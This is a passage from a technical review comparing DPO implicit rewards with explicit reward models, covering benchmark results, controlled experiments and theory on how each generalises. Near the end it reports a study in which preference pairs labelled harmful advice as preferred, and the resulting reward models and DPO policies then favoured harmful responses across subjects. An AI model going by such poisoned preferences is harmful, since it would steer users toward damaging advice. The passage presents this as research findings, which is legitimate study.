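The other DPO models near the top of the ranking followed the same pattern. Nine DPO models, including two of the Tülu models, were in the top 20. Eight scored above 91% on chat, but all nine scored between 48% and 56% on the older datasets, which contain human judgments of dialogues, Reddit answers and summaries.

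The chat pairs are easy. In 100 of the 358, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred response and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, wrote the rejected one. In another 95, the preferred response came from Tülu 2 DPO 70B itself. A DPO model tends to score its own outputs highly, because the average implicit reward of text sampled from the policy is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is never negative. Tülu 2 DPO 70B ranked all 95 of those pairs correctly, but so did several explicit reward models, so this tendency probably made little difference.

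Larger Tülu models did better on everything except chat, but the gains on human labels were small. The average over the older datasets weights each one equally, though they range from 221 to 9,000 pairs, so it has a standard error of about one percentage point. The 13B model's 49.5% is therefore indistinguishable from chance, and the 70B model's score is only slightly better than chance. The Qwen1.5 chat models did not improve with size. They scored 42.9%, 41.2% and 42.3% at 7B, 14B and 72B, all clearly below chance.

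The explicit reward models UltraRM-13B (72.9%) and PairRM (69.6%) had an advantage on the older datasets because they were trained on other pairs from the same sources. The Starling models were not trained on those sources, but Starling-RM-34B still scored 71.4%. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B Instruct, prompted to act as judges, scored 73.6% and 70.4%. Their pretraining may have included some of this public data, but they weren't trained specifically to predict the labels. Related training data therefore can't easily explain the whole gap.

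Using the wrong reference model could also explain some of the low scores, because the developers of Mixtral and the Qwen models didn't document which reference models they used. This is less likely for Tülu 2, because the Allen Institute developed those models and also led the work on RewardBench.

In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) machine-translated RewardBench's pairs into 23 languages, removed badly translated pairs, and kept the original labels. Tülu 2 DPO 13B averaged 68.1%, compared with 66.9% for an explicit reward model of the same size from the later Tülu 2.5 family and 76.2% for the best explicit reward model.

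Gureja and colleagues also added pairs of translations between English and either German or Chinese, with labels based on human translators' ratings. All four explicit reward models they tested ranked in the top ten on these pairs, and none of the implicit rewards did. The Tülu 2.5 reward model was therefore ahead of Tülu 2 DPO 13B on the human-labelled pairs, though it was slightly behind on the machine-translated ones.

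### How much annotator disagreement explains

Lambert and colleagues say that accuracy on older datasets such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's has a ceiling of 60–70%, because annotators disagree and no score can match conflicting labels for the same pair. Yet the leading explicit reward models averaged 71–75% across the four datasets, so the ceiling can't be a strict limit on that average.

One possible reason is that agreement between annotators differs from the highest accuracy a score can reach. Suppose that in every pair, 80% of people prefer the same response. Two randomly chosen people then agree $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%, of the time. A score that always ranks the majority's choice higher matches 80% of individual labels.

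If two annotators agree on 70% of pairs, the best possible accuracy lies between 70% and 82%. It is 70% if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 82% if people split in the same proportion on every pair. If the published ceiling refers to agreement between two annotators, results of 71–75% are not surprising.

Disagreement doesn't explain why the DPO models did so much worse on the same pairs. Suppose, as a rough allowance for noise, that a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, so a perfect model would score 75%. By the earlier formula for noisy labels, the best of the nine DPO results, 55.7%, then corresponds to a true accuracy of 61%. The lowest of the eight results for explicit reward models, 71.4%, corresponds to 93%, so correcting for random noise widens the gap.

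The explicit reward models may be better judges of quality, or they may have learned to reproduce annotators' shared biases. Human-labelled datasets alone can't separate these two explanations.

### Pairs with a known error

A benchmark can separate style from correctness by using pairs in which the two favour different responses. In most pairs in *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o wrote both responses. For chat, the researchers induced it to add a factual error to a correct answer, and human annotators confirmed that one response was right and the other wrong. In one example, an explanation of Schrödinger's cat refers to quantum entanglement instead of superposition. For maths and code, GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and the researchers paired an answer that passed an automatic check with one that failed. Safety pairs contrast a helpful answer with a refusal,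 and the correct one depends on whether the request is harmful.

Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting, so every pair has nine combinations. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the "easy" combinations, the wrong response has it in the "hard" ones, and both have the same style in the "normal" ones.

Liu and colleagues also compared implicit and explicit rewards from the Tülu 2.5 family, matched by training dataset. The reference model was Tülu 2 13B. The last column gives results for scoring responses by the policy's log-probability alone.

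| Training dataset | Implicit reward | Explicit reward model | Without the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 62.1 | 60.1 | 54.4 |
| Stack Exchange | 59.9 | 56.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 58.8 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 57.5 | 52.2 | 47.8 |

The implicit reward did better than an explicit reward model on all four datasets, by 2.0 to 5.3 percentage points. Accuracy falls without the reference model, so Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model is responsible for the advantage. That fall shows only that the implicit reward needs its reference model, not why it did better than an explicit reward model.

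The models were also not fully matched. Lambert and colleagues note that developers usually train explicit reward models for one pass through the data and DPO models for more than one. DPO also keeps the policy close to the reference model, while the usual loss for an explicit reward model has no such constraint. Either difference could affect accuracy.

Explicit reward models still led RM-Bench's overall ranking. The best, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1%. Only two DPO models were in the top 20, SOLAR 10.7B Instruct at 64.8% and Tülu 2 DPO 13B at 63.8%, and style affected them in opposite ways:

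| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (explicit) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B (implicit) | 86.9 | 66.7 | 37.7 |
| SOLAR 10.7B Instruct (implicit) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

A score that ignored style would have about the same accuracy in all three columns. Tülu 2 DPO and Skywork favour elaborate responses, while SOLAR favours plainer ones. The two DPO models, Tülu 2 DPO and SOLAR, are about equally accurate when both responses have the same style.

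*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) later found another contrast between the same two models. The study altered RM-Bench's chat pairs in ten ways, such as adding typing errors to the prompt or rewriting the responses at greater length. It then measured how much 26 reward models' confidence in the correct response fell, where confidence is the Bradley–Terry probability computed from the two rewards. Tülu 2 DPO 13B showed no statistically significant loss under any of the ten changes. SOLAR had the largest losses of all 26 models when the responses became longer or gained Markdown formatting, with average losses of 0.77 and 0.91 times the standard deviation of the changes across pairs, respectively. SOLAR's high accuracy on hard pairs is therefore not evidence that its judgment is unaffected by style. Since both models were trained with DPO, the contrast also suggests that the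 scoring method doesn't determine how a reward responds to style.

Scores also depend on how researchers construct the errors. Tülu 2 DPO 13B scored 73.2% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, but only 51.4% on maths and 51.8% on code in RM-Bench. RewardBench's maths pairs compare a reference solution with a language model's wrong answer, so the source of the text could reveal which is correct. The solutions in each of its code pairs are nearly identical, so most of the log-ratio cancels in the margin and the remainder depends on the bug. RM-Bench compares solutions that GPT-4o wrote separately, so harmless differences in wording can easily outweigh an error. Explicit reward models in the top 20 also scored only 50–59% on code, so the low scores are not specific to implicit rewards.

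### Preferences that change with the prompt

A score can reflect the general quality of writing but not how well a response meets the requirements of a particular prompt. The RMGAP benchmark by Zhou and Li tests for this with labels made by language models. For each of 1,097 tasks, a language model wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technicality and other aspects of style. A model then wrote a prompt to suit each response. When the task was to define armed robbery, for example, a terse, formal response matched a request from someone preparing legal documents, and a chatty one matched a request for help explaining the crime to teenagers. Two language models reviewed the results, a third settled disagreements, and people checked a random 20% of the tasks.

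Each response is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three. A score that ignored the prompt would therefore rank the four responses in the same order every time. Its accuracy would be exactly 50% on pairs and 25% when picking from all four, the same as guessing. Consistently favoring long, formal or polished text, whatever the prompt, therefore can't raise the result.

| Score | Pairs | Best of four |
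|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Zephyr 7B Beta (implicit) | 54.5 | 29.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO (implicit) | 55.4 | 31.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B reward model (explicit) | 62.7 | 39.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (explicit) | 70.0 | 49.2 |

Both implicit rewards were only slightly better than guessing. A system that used Tülu 3 8B DPO to choose among four candidates would pick a wrong one more than two-thirds of the time. Even the best explicit reward model was wrong about half the time.

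Zhou and Li also gave each model three paraphrases of every prompt. The implicit rewards ranked the four responses in the same order for all three paraphrases in 56% and 59% of cases, close to the 60% for the most consistent explicit reward model. Scores that depend more on the response than on the prompt would be expected to give stable rankings with accuracy near chance.

Length may contribute to this. Zhou and Li sum the log-ratios of all tokens, and the wordiest responses averaged 1,117 tokens, compared with 528 for the tersest. If DPO made a certain style slightly more probable at every token, the effect would accumulate over hundreds of tokens and could outweigh the influence of the prompt. Zhou and Li did not test this explanation, and it wouldn't account for the mistakes of explicit reward models, which don't sum log-ratios.

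### Why the benchmarks disagree about implicit rewards

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the scoring method, because released models differ in many other ways. Two versions of Zephyr 7B show how much the training data alone can matter. The developers trained both with DPO on UltraFeedback and changed only how they filtered the dataset. One version scored 74.3% on RewardBench's safety pairs and the other 61.0%.

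Selection also favours explicit reward models. Their developers build them to predict preferences and have reason to release the versions that do so best. Developers of DPO models usually want a good chatbot, and may never check how well its implicit reward ranks other models' text. The models also differ in age, since the best explicit reward model on RMGAP dates from 2025 and Zephyr dates from 2023. The two Tülu 3 models are more comparable because they share a base model, but they may not have trained on the same preference pairs. Experiments such as *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) and *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) control for more of these differences by training both kinds of reward model on the same data.

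The same explicit reward model can score well on one benchmark and poorly on another. Among RewardBench's top 20 models, RM-Mistral-7B had the highest score on the older human datasets, at 75.3%, but it scored 50.0% on RMGAP. Unless a fault in one of the tests caused this difference, a model that agrees with typical human choices may still not be sensitive to what a specific prompt calls for.

RM-Bench appears to conflict with the other benchmarks partly because the results compare different things. Its finding in favour of implicit rewards comes from four matched comparisons with gaps of a few points. The best explicit reward models led its overall ranking, as they did in RewardBench and RMGAP.

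The type of label may explain some of the remaining variation in agreement. Implicit rewards have done comparatively well when a polished response is wrong. RewardBench's hard chat section includes 134 pairs in which the rejected response answers a similar but different question. On these pairs, the implicit rewards of Tülu 2 DPO 13B and SOLAR scored 71.6% and 80.6%, compared with 31.3% for Starling-RM-34B and 67.9% for ArmoRM, the best open model overall. These scores also show that implicit rewards don't always ignore the prompt.

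Explicit reward models have done better than implicit ones on human labels and on RMGAP, where the task is to recognise the style that suits a prompt, possibly because they learn more about which styles people like. That would help when the labels reflect style and hurt when style is misleading. But Tülu 2 DPO 13B is a counterexample, since its accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs was lower than that of 14 of the 18 explicit reward models in the top 20. Comparing the matched Tülu 2.5 models' accuracy on easy and hard pairs would test this explanation better.

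Newer benchmarks add little evidence because many leave out implicit rewards. *reWordBench* (2025) drew its candidates only from leading explicit reward models and language models that act as judges, and *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tests only those two types. One model in *Long-form RewardBench* has "DPO-RM" in its name, but it is an explicit reward model. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), which tests reward models for bias against African American Language, does include DPO models and scores them by log-ratio.

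All these benchmarks also use fixed responses, mostly written by other models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy on pairs of such responses can be misleading about accuracy on the policy's own outputs. To label new training pairs, the implicit reward has to rank several responses from the same model. These are likely to be closer in quality than GPT-4 Turbo's are to Alpaca's, so 97% accuracy on RewardBench's chat pairs is a poor guide to how well the labelling will work.

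## Controlled experiments: implicit and explicit reward models trained on the same data

In a controlled experiment, an explicit reward model and a DPO policy start from the same language model and train on the same preference pairs. The explicit model gets a new final layer, while the policy keeps the original one, which gives a probability for every possible next token. Both minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, so they differ mainly in how they calculate a score.

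### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues ran this comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model on HH-RLHF, on UltraFeedback or on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. They then tested it on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets: the two it had not trained on, Nectar (chat), WebGPT (long answers to questions) and a set of summaries. For each kind of reward, they used the learning rate and number of training passes that worked best on UltraFeedback. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three random seeds.

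| Starting model | Training data | Familiar, implicit | Familiar, explicit | Unfamiliar, implicit | Unfamiliar, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma 7B | Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
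| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral 7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments on familiar data and in over 90% on unfamiliar data. Across the unfamiliar settings, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at most. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset poorly predicted which reward would be more accurate on unfamiliar data. With Gemma 7B and HH-RLHF, for example, the implicit reward was 3.6 points more accurate on familiar pairs but 2.0 points less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

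The 90% figure probably compares averages over the five unfamiliar datasets, since results for single datasets were more mixed. In a breakdown for Gemma 2B, the explicit model won 11 of 15 comparisons. The implicit reward trained on Arena was about a point ahead on UltraFeedback and Nectar, which also consist of chatbot answers.

The results were least consistent on reasoning. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, Gemma 2B's implicit reward scored 73.6% after training on Arena, compared with 62.0% for the explicit model. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward scored 71.7% and the explicit model 83.0%.

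Lin and colleagues used Gemma 2B to test the implicit and explicit reward models on unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses separately. For new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles labelled by the same annotators. For new responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts, had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, and used GPT-4 to label them. The explicit model was more accurate in both tests. Developers usually encounter new responses when they label a policy's own outputs. In a trial of repeated DPO training, the explicit model's labels also led to a higher win rate.

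### How training on one pair changes other scores

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap by calculating how one training step on a pair changes the score of another response. For this calculation, they assumed that training adjusts only the final layer, so the model's internal vectors stay fixed.

An explicit model's score is the dot product of its final layer with $h(x,y)$, the internal vector the model has after reading the whole prompt and response. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the score of a response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ by

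$$\Delta r = \eta\, g\; h(\bar x,\bar y)\cdot\big[h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big]$$

Here $g$ is $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is also the weight in DPO's gradient. The score of $\bar y$ rises if its vector is more closely aligned with the preferred response's vector than with the rejected one's. Language models tend to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, so training on "yes" can also raise the score of "certainly".

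The implicit reward has a more complicated formula because it adds up a score for every token:

$$\Delta \hat r \approx \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \Big[\sum_{j,k} \rho_{jk}(y_w)\; h(\bar x,\bar y_{<j})\cdot h(x,y_{w,<k}) \;-\; \sum_{j,k} \rho_{jk}(y_l)\; h(\bar x,\bar y_{<j})\cdot h(x,y_{l,<k})\Big]$$

The sums pair every token $j$ of the new response with every token $k$ of the training response, and each $h$ is the internal vector just before the token in question. The coefficient $\rho$ depends on the tokens themselves:

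$$\rho_{jk}(y) = \mathbf{1}[\bar y_j = y_k] - \pi(\bar y_j \mid x,y_{<k}) - \pi(y_k \mid \bar x,\bar y_{<j}) + \sum_v \pi(v \mid \bar x,\bar y_{<j})\,\pi(v \mid x,y_{<k})$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. When they are the same, $\rho$ is positive, and the implicit reward moves much as an explicit model's score would. When they differ, $\rho$ can be negative, especially if each token would have been likely in the other's place. This is often true of synonyms, so a step that raises the reward of one wording can lower the reward of another with the same meaning.

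An invented example with one prompt and four one-word answers shows the effect. In training, "Yes" is the preferred answer and "No" is the rejected one. The change in implicit reward is proportional to the difference between the two coefficients, shown in the last column.

| Answer | Probability | $\rho$ with "Yes" | $\rho$ with "No" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
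| Sure | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| No | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.9 | −1.2 |
| Never | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

Training raises the implicit reward for "Yes" and lowers it for "No", as intended. But it lowers the implicit reward for "Sure" and "Never" by the same amount, so the implicit reward model doesn't learn which of them is better. An explicit reward model would learn to prefer "Sure" if the internal vectors placed "Sure" nearer to "Yes" and "Never" nearer to "No".

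### New answers and new questions

Razin and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in a simple setting. If every training response is a single token and the internal vectors are fixed, the implicit reward has an accuracy of exactly 50% on pairs of one-token responses that never appeared in training. The term that makes a prompt's probabilities add up to 1 is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels from the margin, and training changes the output vectors only of tokens in the training pairs. However long training runs, two unseen tokens keep their original relative probability. Their implicit rewards are therefore equal, and a tie counts as half correct.

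The theorem gives a minimum accuracy for the explicit model. One direction in the space of internal vectors separates preferred from rejected training responses by the widest gap. After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks at least the test pairs that this direction ranks correctly. Those could be nearly all of the test pairs or very few, depending on how well the internal vectors capture the relevant distinction.

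These assumptions are far from normal practice. Most responses contain many tokens, nearly all of which appear somewhere in the training data. Developers also usually train every layer, which can change the relative probability of unseen tokens. The theorem isolates a mechanism, but experiments are needed to show how much it matters in ordinary training.

*On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) proves that an implicit reward can rank new examples correctly with high probability, which might seem to conflict with the theorem. In the paper's experiments, the model answers "Yes" or "No" to statements that may or may not fit a personality, such as a cautious one. In its formula for one-token answers, a training pair's effect on the margin of a new pair is proportional to the similarity of the two prompts' internal vectors multiplied by the overlap between the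 answers. The overlap is 2 if the preferred and rejected answers are the same in both pairs, −2 if they are reversed, and 0 if the pairs have no answers in common.

When every answer is "Yes" or "No", the overlap is never zero, so what the model learns from one statement can carry over to similar ones. The overlap is always zero for entirely new answers, as in the theorem, so the two papers are consistent. An implicit reward can generalise to new questions when the possible answers stay the same, but ranking and labelling usually involve new answers.

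### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with every layer trained, using prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answer always agreed and the rejected one disagreed. Each of the 80 training prompts had one of four agreeing answers, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and one of four disagreeing answers, such as "My judgement: never". They then tested paraphrases of these answers, including "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

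Across four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the explicit reward was right 100% of the time on both the original and the paraphrased answers. The implicit reward was also right 100% of the time on the original answers, but only 2.2% of the time on paraphrased answers to the training prompts and 1.9% on paraphrased answers to new prompts. Changing the learning rate or $\beta$ made little difference.

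An accuracy of 2% is far below the 50% in the theorem, which is also what guessing would give. The implicit reward consistently ranked the paraphrases in the wrong order, as can happen when $\rho$ is negative. The choice of wording may have contributed, because both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", as did two of the four disagreeing answers in training. A score that had learned to penalise "My" would rank the paraphrases backwards, though it would still be relying on surface wording. The experiment used only two paraphrases of each kind, so it is better evidence of how badly an implicit reward can fail than of how often it does.

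In the larger experiments, Razin and colleagues used six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained both kinds of reward model on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, and separately on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. Both kinds reached over 99% accuracy on the training pairs. Each test set had 200 pairs. "New wording" means paraphrases and translations for the UltraFeedback models, and a different set of maths solutions for the RewardMATH models.

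| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New subject (maths and code) | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New subject (chat and code) | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models were better with new wording, as the theory predicts, and they also had larger margins relative to the spread of their scores. Implicit rewards did as well or better on new subjects. The averages hide large differences between test sets, however:

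| Test set | Explicit, trained on UltraFeedback | Implicit, trained on UltraFeedback | Explicit, trained on RewardMATH | Implicit, trained on RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
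| RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

If implicit rewards depend more on exact wording than explicit rewards do, rewording the responses should lower their accuracy more. For the models trained on UltraFeedback, paraphrasing lowered both accuracies by similar amounts, 6.5 points for the explicit reward and 6.7 for the implicit one. Translation lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by 9 to 11 points and the implicit reward's by only about 3. The implicit reward had less accuracy to lose, since it started only 14.6 points above guessing. Paraphrasing removed almost half of that margin, compared with about a quarter of the explicit reward's. But translation still removed a larger share of the explicit reward's margin, which doesn't fit the theory well. The explicit model already had most of its advantage on the original wording.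 Razin and colleagues attribute that advantage to the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording too, because new responses from the same dataset also use different words from the training responses.

The largest gap in favour of explicit models, 98.8% against 51.5% on RewardBench's maths pairs, may come from recognising who wrote a solution rather than judging whether its reasoning is sound. The right and wrong solutions come from different sources, and a small explicit model ranked almost all of them correctly after seeing 1,000 examples. Explicit models trained on UltraFeedback were close to guessing on the same pairs.

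Implicit rewards did better than explicit reward models on code, by 7.6 points with one training dataset and 13.6 with the other. Sensitivity to individual tokens might help in comparing these nearly identical programs, but no experiment has tested this.

Some other explanations look less likely. With Llama 3.1 8B, the pattern persisted when the explicit model averaged its internal vectors over the whole response, and when the implicit reward had no reference model. Razin and colleagues also asked the model whether a response was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. After training on UltraFeedback, this method scored 71.4% on the same dataset, 66.6% on new wording and 61.6% on new subjects, much closer to the explicit reward than to the implicit one. So using a token probability as a score isn't a problem in itself, but the implicit reward differs in using the probabilities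 of the response's own tokens.

The 10.6-point gap on UltraFeedback itself is much larger than the gap of at most 2.7 points that Lin and colleagues found. They trained on about 100,000 examples, 50 times as many as the later experiments used, so implicit rewards may need more data to reach the same accuracy. Tuning could also explain the difference, because Lin and colleagues chose separate settings for each kind of reward, while the later experiments used the same learning rate and number of passes for both.

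### Does learning to judge require learning to write?

A rival explanation is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a sudoku. An explicit reward model only has to check answers, but raising the implicit reward of a correct answer also makes the policy more likely to write it. DPO might therefore have to learn to produce correct answers in order to learn to check them.

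In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) developed a version of this argument to explain why RLHF often produces better models than DPO. They trained three kinds of reward on the same summaries of Reddit posts, starting from the same Pythia models: an explicit reward, the policy's total log-probability with no reference model, and DPO's implicit reward. The explicit reward was the most accurate on held-out pairs, and DPO's was the least accurate. They found the same order when they used each reward to pick the best of many new summaries.

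In theory, the three should do equally well. Swamy and colleagues prove that if reward models and policies can represent the same set of rewards, then RLHF and direct training have the same optimum under ideal conditions. They conclude that the difference must come from learning with limited data. Networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, and a rule for recognising a good summary may be simpler than a policy for writing one. In their view, training an implicit reward still involves the harder task, because a token's score depends on the value of everything that could follow it, and learning those values amounts to learning the policy.

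If their explanation is right, an explicit reward should have no advantage when judging is no easier than writing. Normally, training on the policy's own summaries, labelled by an explicit reward model, produced a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than DPO on the original pairs. With two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, adding a round of training on the explicit model's labels after DPO improved the win rate by only about 1 point. The extra round brought no improvement when the researchers replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a person's summary. A model that could judge by ROUGE-L accurately would have to know the person's summary, and could then just write it. Both results fit the explanation, but the experiments measured the policy's writing, not the accuracy of its implicit reward.

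Razin and colleagues prove that judging well doesn't require writing well. An implicit reward can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one even if

$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \le e^{\delta/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x)$$

Multiplying the reference model's probability for each correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1 produces such a policy. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the factor is 148. If the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the new policy solves it at most about once in 6,700, yet its implicit reward ranks every pair correctly.

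One experiment compared implicit and explicit reward models on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. Researchers trained both models from Pythia 1B on the same 1,000 networks of ten points, each with a valid route as the preferred response and an invalid one as the rejected response. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%. The policy behind the implicit reward produced no valid routes, even for the networks it had trained on, though the researchers sampled only one attempt per network.

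This proof rules out the claim that a model must be able to write correct answers before its implicit reward can identify them. Swamy and colleagues' argument is harder to rule out because it is about how much data learning requires, and the proof shows only that a suitable policy exists, not that a network can learn it easily. To generate from that policy one token at a time, a network would need to estimate how likely each partial answer is to end up correct, which is the difficulty they describe.

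The experiment is also some evidence against their argument, because 1,000 examples were enough for both kinds of reward. But the test may have been easy. If the invalid routes were random orderings, only about four of the ten steps in each would follow a real connection, so a model could spot most invalid routes without checking every step.

The March 2025 paper by Swamy and colleagues doesn't address this objection. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing may help explain why DPO and RLHF produce policies of different quality. They dispute only that it explains the accuracy of implicit rewards.

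### Newer comparisons

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, found the same advantage for explicit models using Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B. They trained on about 4,700 prompts from HH-RLHF, replacing the human labels with labels from a reward model based on Mistral 7B. For each test prompt, they generated between 2 and 16 responses and used each kind of reward to pick the best and the worst. The explicit model was more accurate at every number of responses. This test is closer than most to the way developers use scores to label new pairs.

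The researchers propose that implicit rewards are too flexible. In Pythia 1.4B, the explicit reward's final layer has about 2,000 parameters, while the layer that produces token probabilities has about 103 million. When the researchers assigned labels at random, the implicit reward memorised them completely and the explicit reward stayed at chance. A reward that fits noise this easily may need more data to learn the real pattern, which would be consistent with the larger gap in the small UltraFeedback experiment. But if training also adjusted the layers below, the explicit model had more than a billion parameters with which to memorise labels, and it might have failed to do so because it learned more slowly rather than because it lacked capacity.

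The comparison was not perfectly matched either. Zhang and colleagues say they used the same learning rate and batch size throughout, but their appendix lists a learning rate ten times higher and a batch size twice as large for the explicit model. The labels also came from an explicit reward model, which may be easier for another explicit model to imitate.

Strong generalisation can be harmful when the training labels are bad. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, labelled harmful advice as preferred in 1,000 pairs about either medicine or finance, and tested the resulting models on eight subjects. Explicit reward models preferred the harmful response in 88% to 96% of test pairs. Training on polite medical answers instead gave a rate of only 9.5%, so narrow training alone doesn't explain the result. After DPO on the same harmful pairs, Llama 3.1 8B favoured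 the harmful response in 67% to 71% of cases, and Qwen3 8B in 30% to 31%.

These figures probably understate how far the implicit reward generalised. Puri and Prakash scored the DPO models by average log-probability per token, without subtracting the reference model's. Before training, Qwen3 8B gave the harmful response the higher score in 22.5% of pairs. In many of the other pairs, DPO could have made the harmful response relatively more likely without raising its score above the other response's. The implicit reward would be higher for the harmful response in all of those pairs if the two responses were of similar length. The starting points also differed, because the explicit models were finished reward models that had already been trained on 26 million pairs.

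### Model size and the source of the labels

None of these experiments used a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so they can't show whether the gap persists in the much larger models that companies deploy. The only evidence on size within one study comes from Lin and colleagues, and it is mixed. On unfamiliar data, the explicit reward's average lead was 3.7 points for Gemma 2B and 1.4 for Gemma 7B, but 3.2 for Mistral 7B.

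GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and Nectar, and the labels for maths and Hamiltonian cycles record whether an answer is correct. The best evidence about human preferences therefore comes from Lin and colleagues, because people labelled four of their six datasets. In the breakdown for Gemma 2B on unfamiliar data, the explicit model's lead averaged 2.0 points over the ten comparisons with human labels and 2.3 points over the five with GPT-4's. Both are smaller than the 3.7-point lead in the main results, perhaps because the breakdown covers fewer runs. The advantage doesn't seem to depend on whether people or a model did the labelling. It also probably doesn't come only from copying the quirks of one group of raters, since most of the unfamiliar datasets had different raters from the training data.

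## Score comparisons: agreement with reward models pair by pair

Two scores can be equally accurate and still disagree about many individual pairs. If each is right on 70% of pairs and their errors are independent, both are right on 49% and both are wrong on 9%, so they agree on 58%. With other patterns of error, agreement could range from 40%, if they are never wrong on the same pair, to 100%, if they are always wrong on the same pairs.

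Agreement above 58% means the scores share something, which could be signal or error. Suppose that 40% of pairs are so easy that both scores always rank them correctly, and that on the rest each score picks at random, independently of the other. Each is then right on 70% of pairs, and they agree on 70%. Now suppose that both scores favor the longer response on 29% of pairs, which is right 70% of the time, and that they are independently right 70% of the time on the others. Accuracy and agreement are again 70%. In both cases the two scores are right together on 55% of pairs and wrong together on 15%, so we can't distinguish shared signal from shared error by counting right and wrong answers. We need further information, such as the lengths of the responses or labels from other people.

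### Correlations between margins

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, compared implicit and explicit margins on the same pairs to choose training data for DPO. The explicit scores came from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, then the best reward model of its size on RewardBench. For the implicit scores, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. On UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 training pairs, they describe the correlation between the two margins as "notably weak". Some pairs with large positive implicit margins had strongly negative explicit ones, and vice versa. They found little correlation on any of the four datasets they show in scatter plots, but they give no coefficients.

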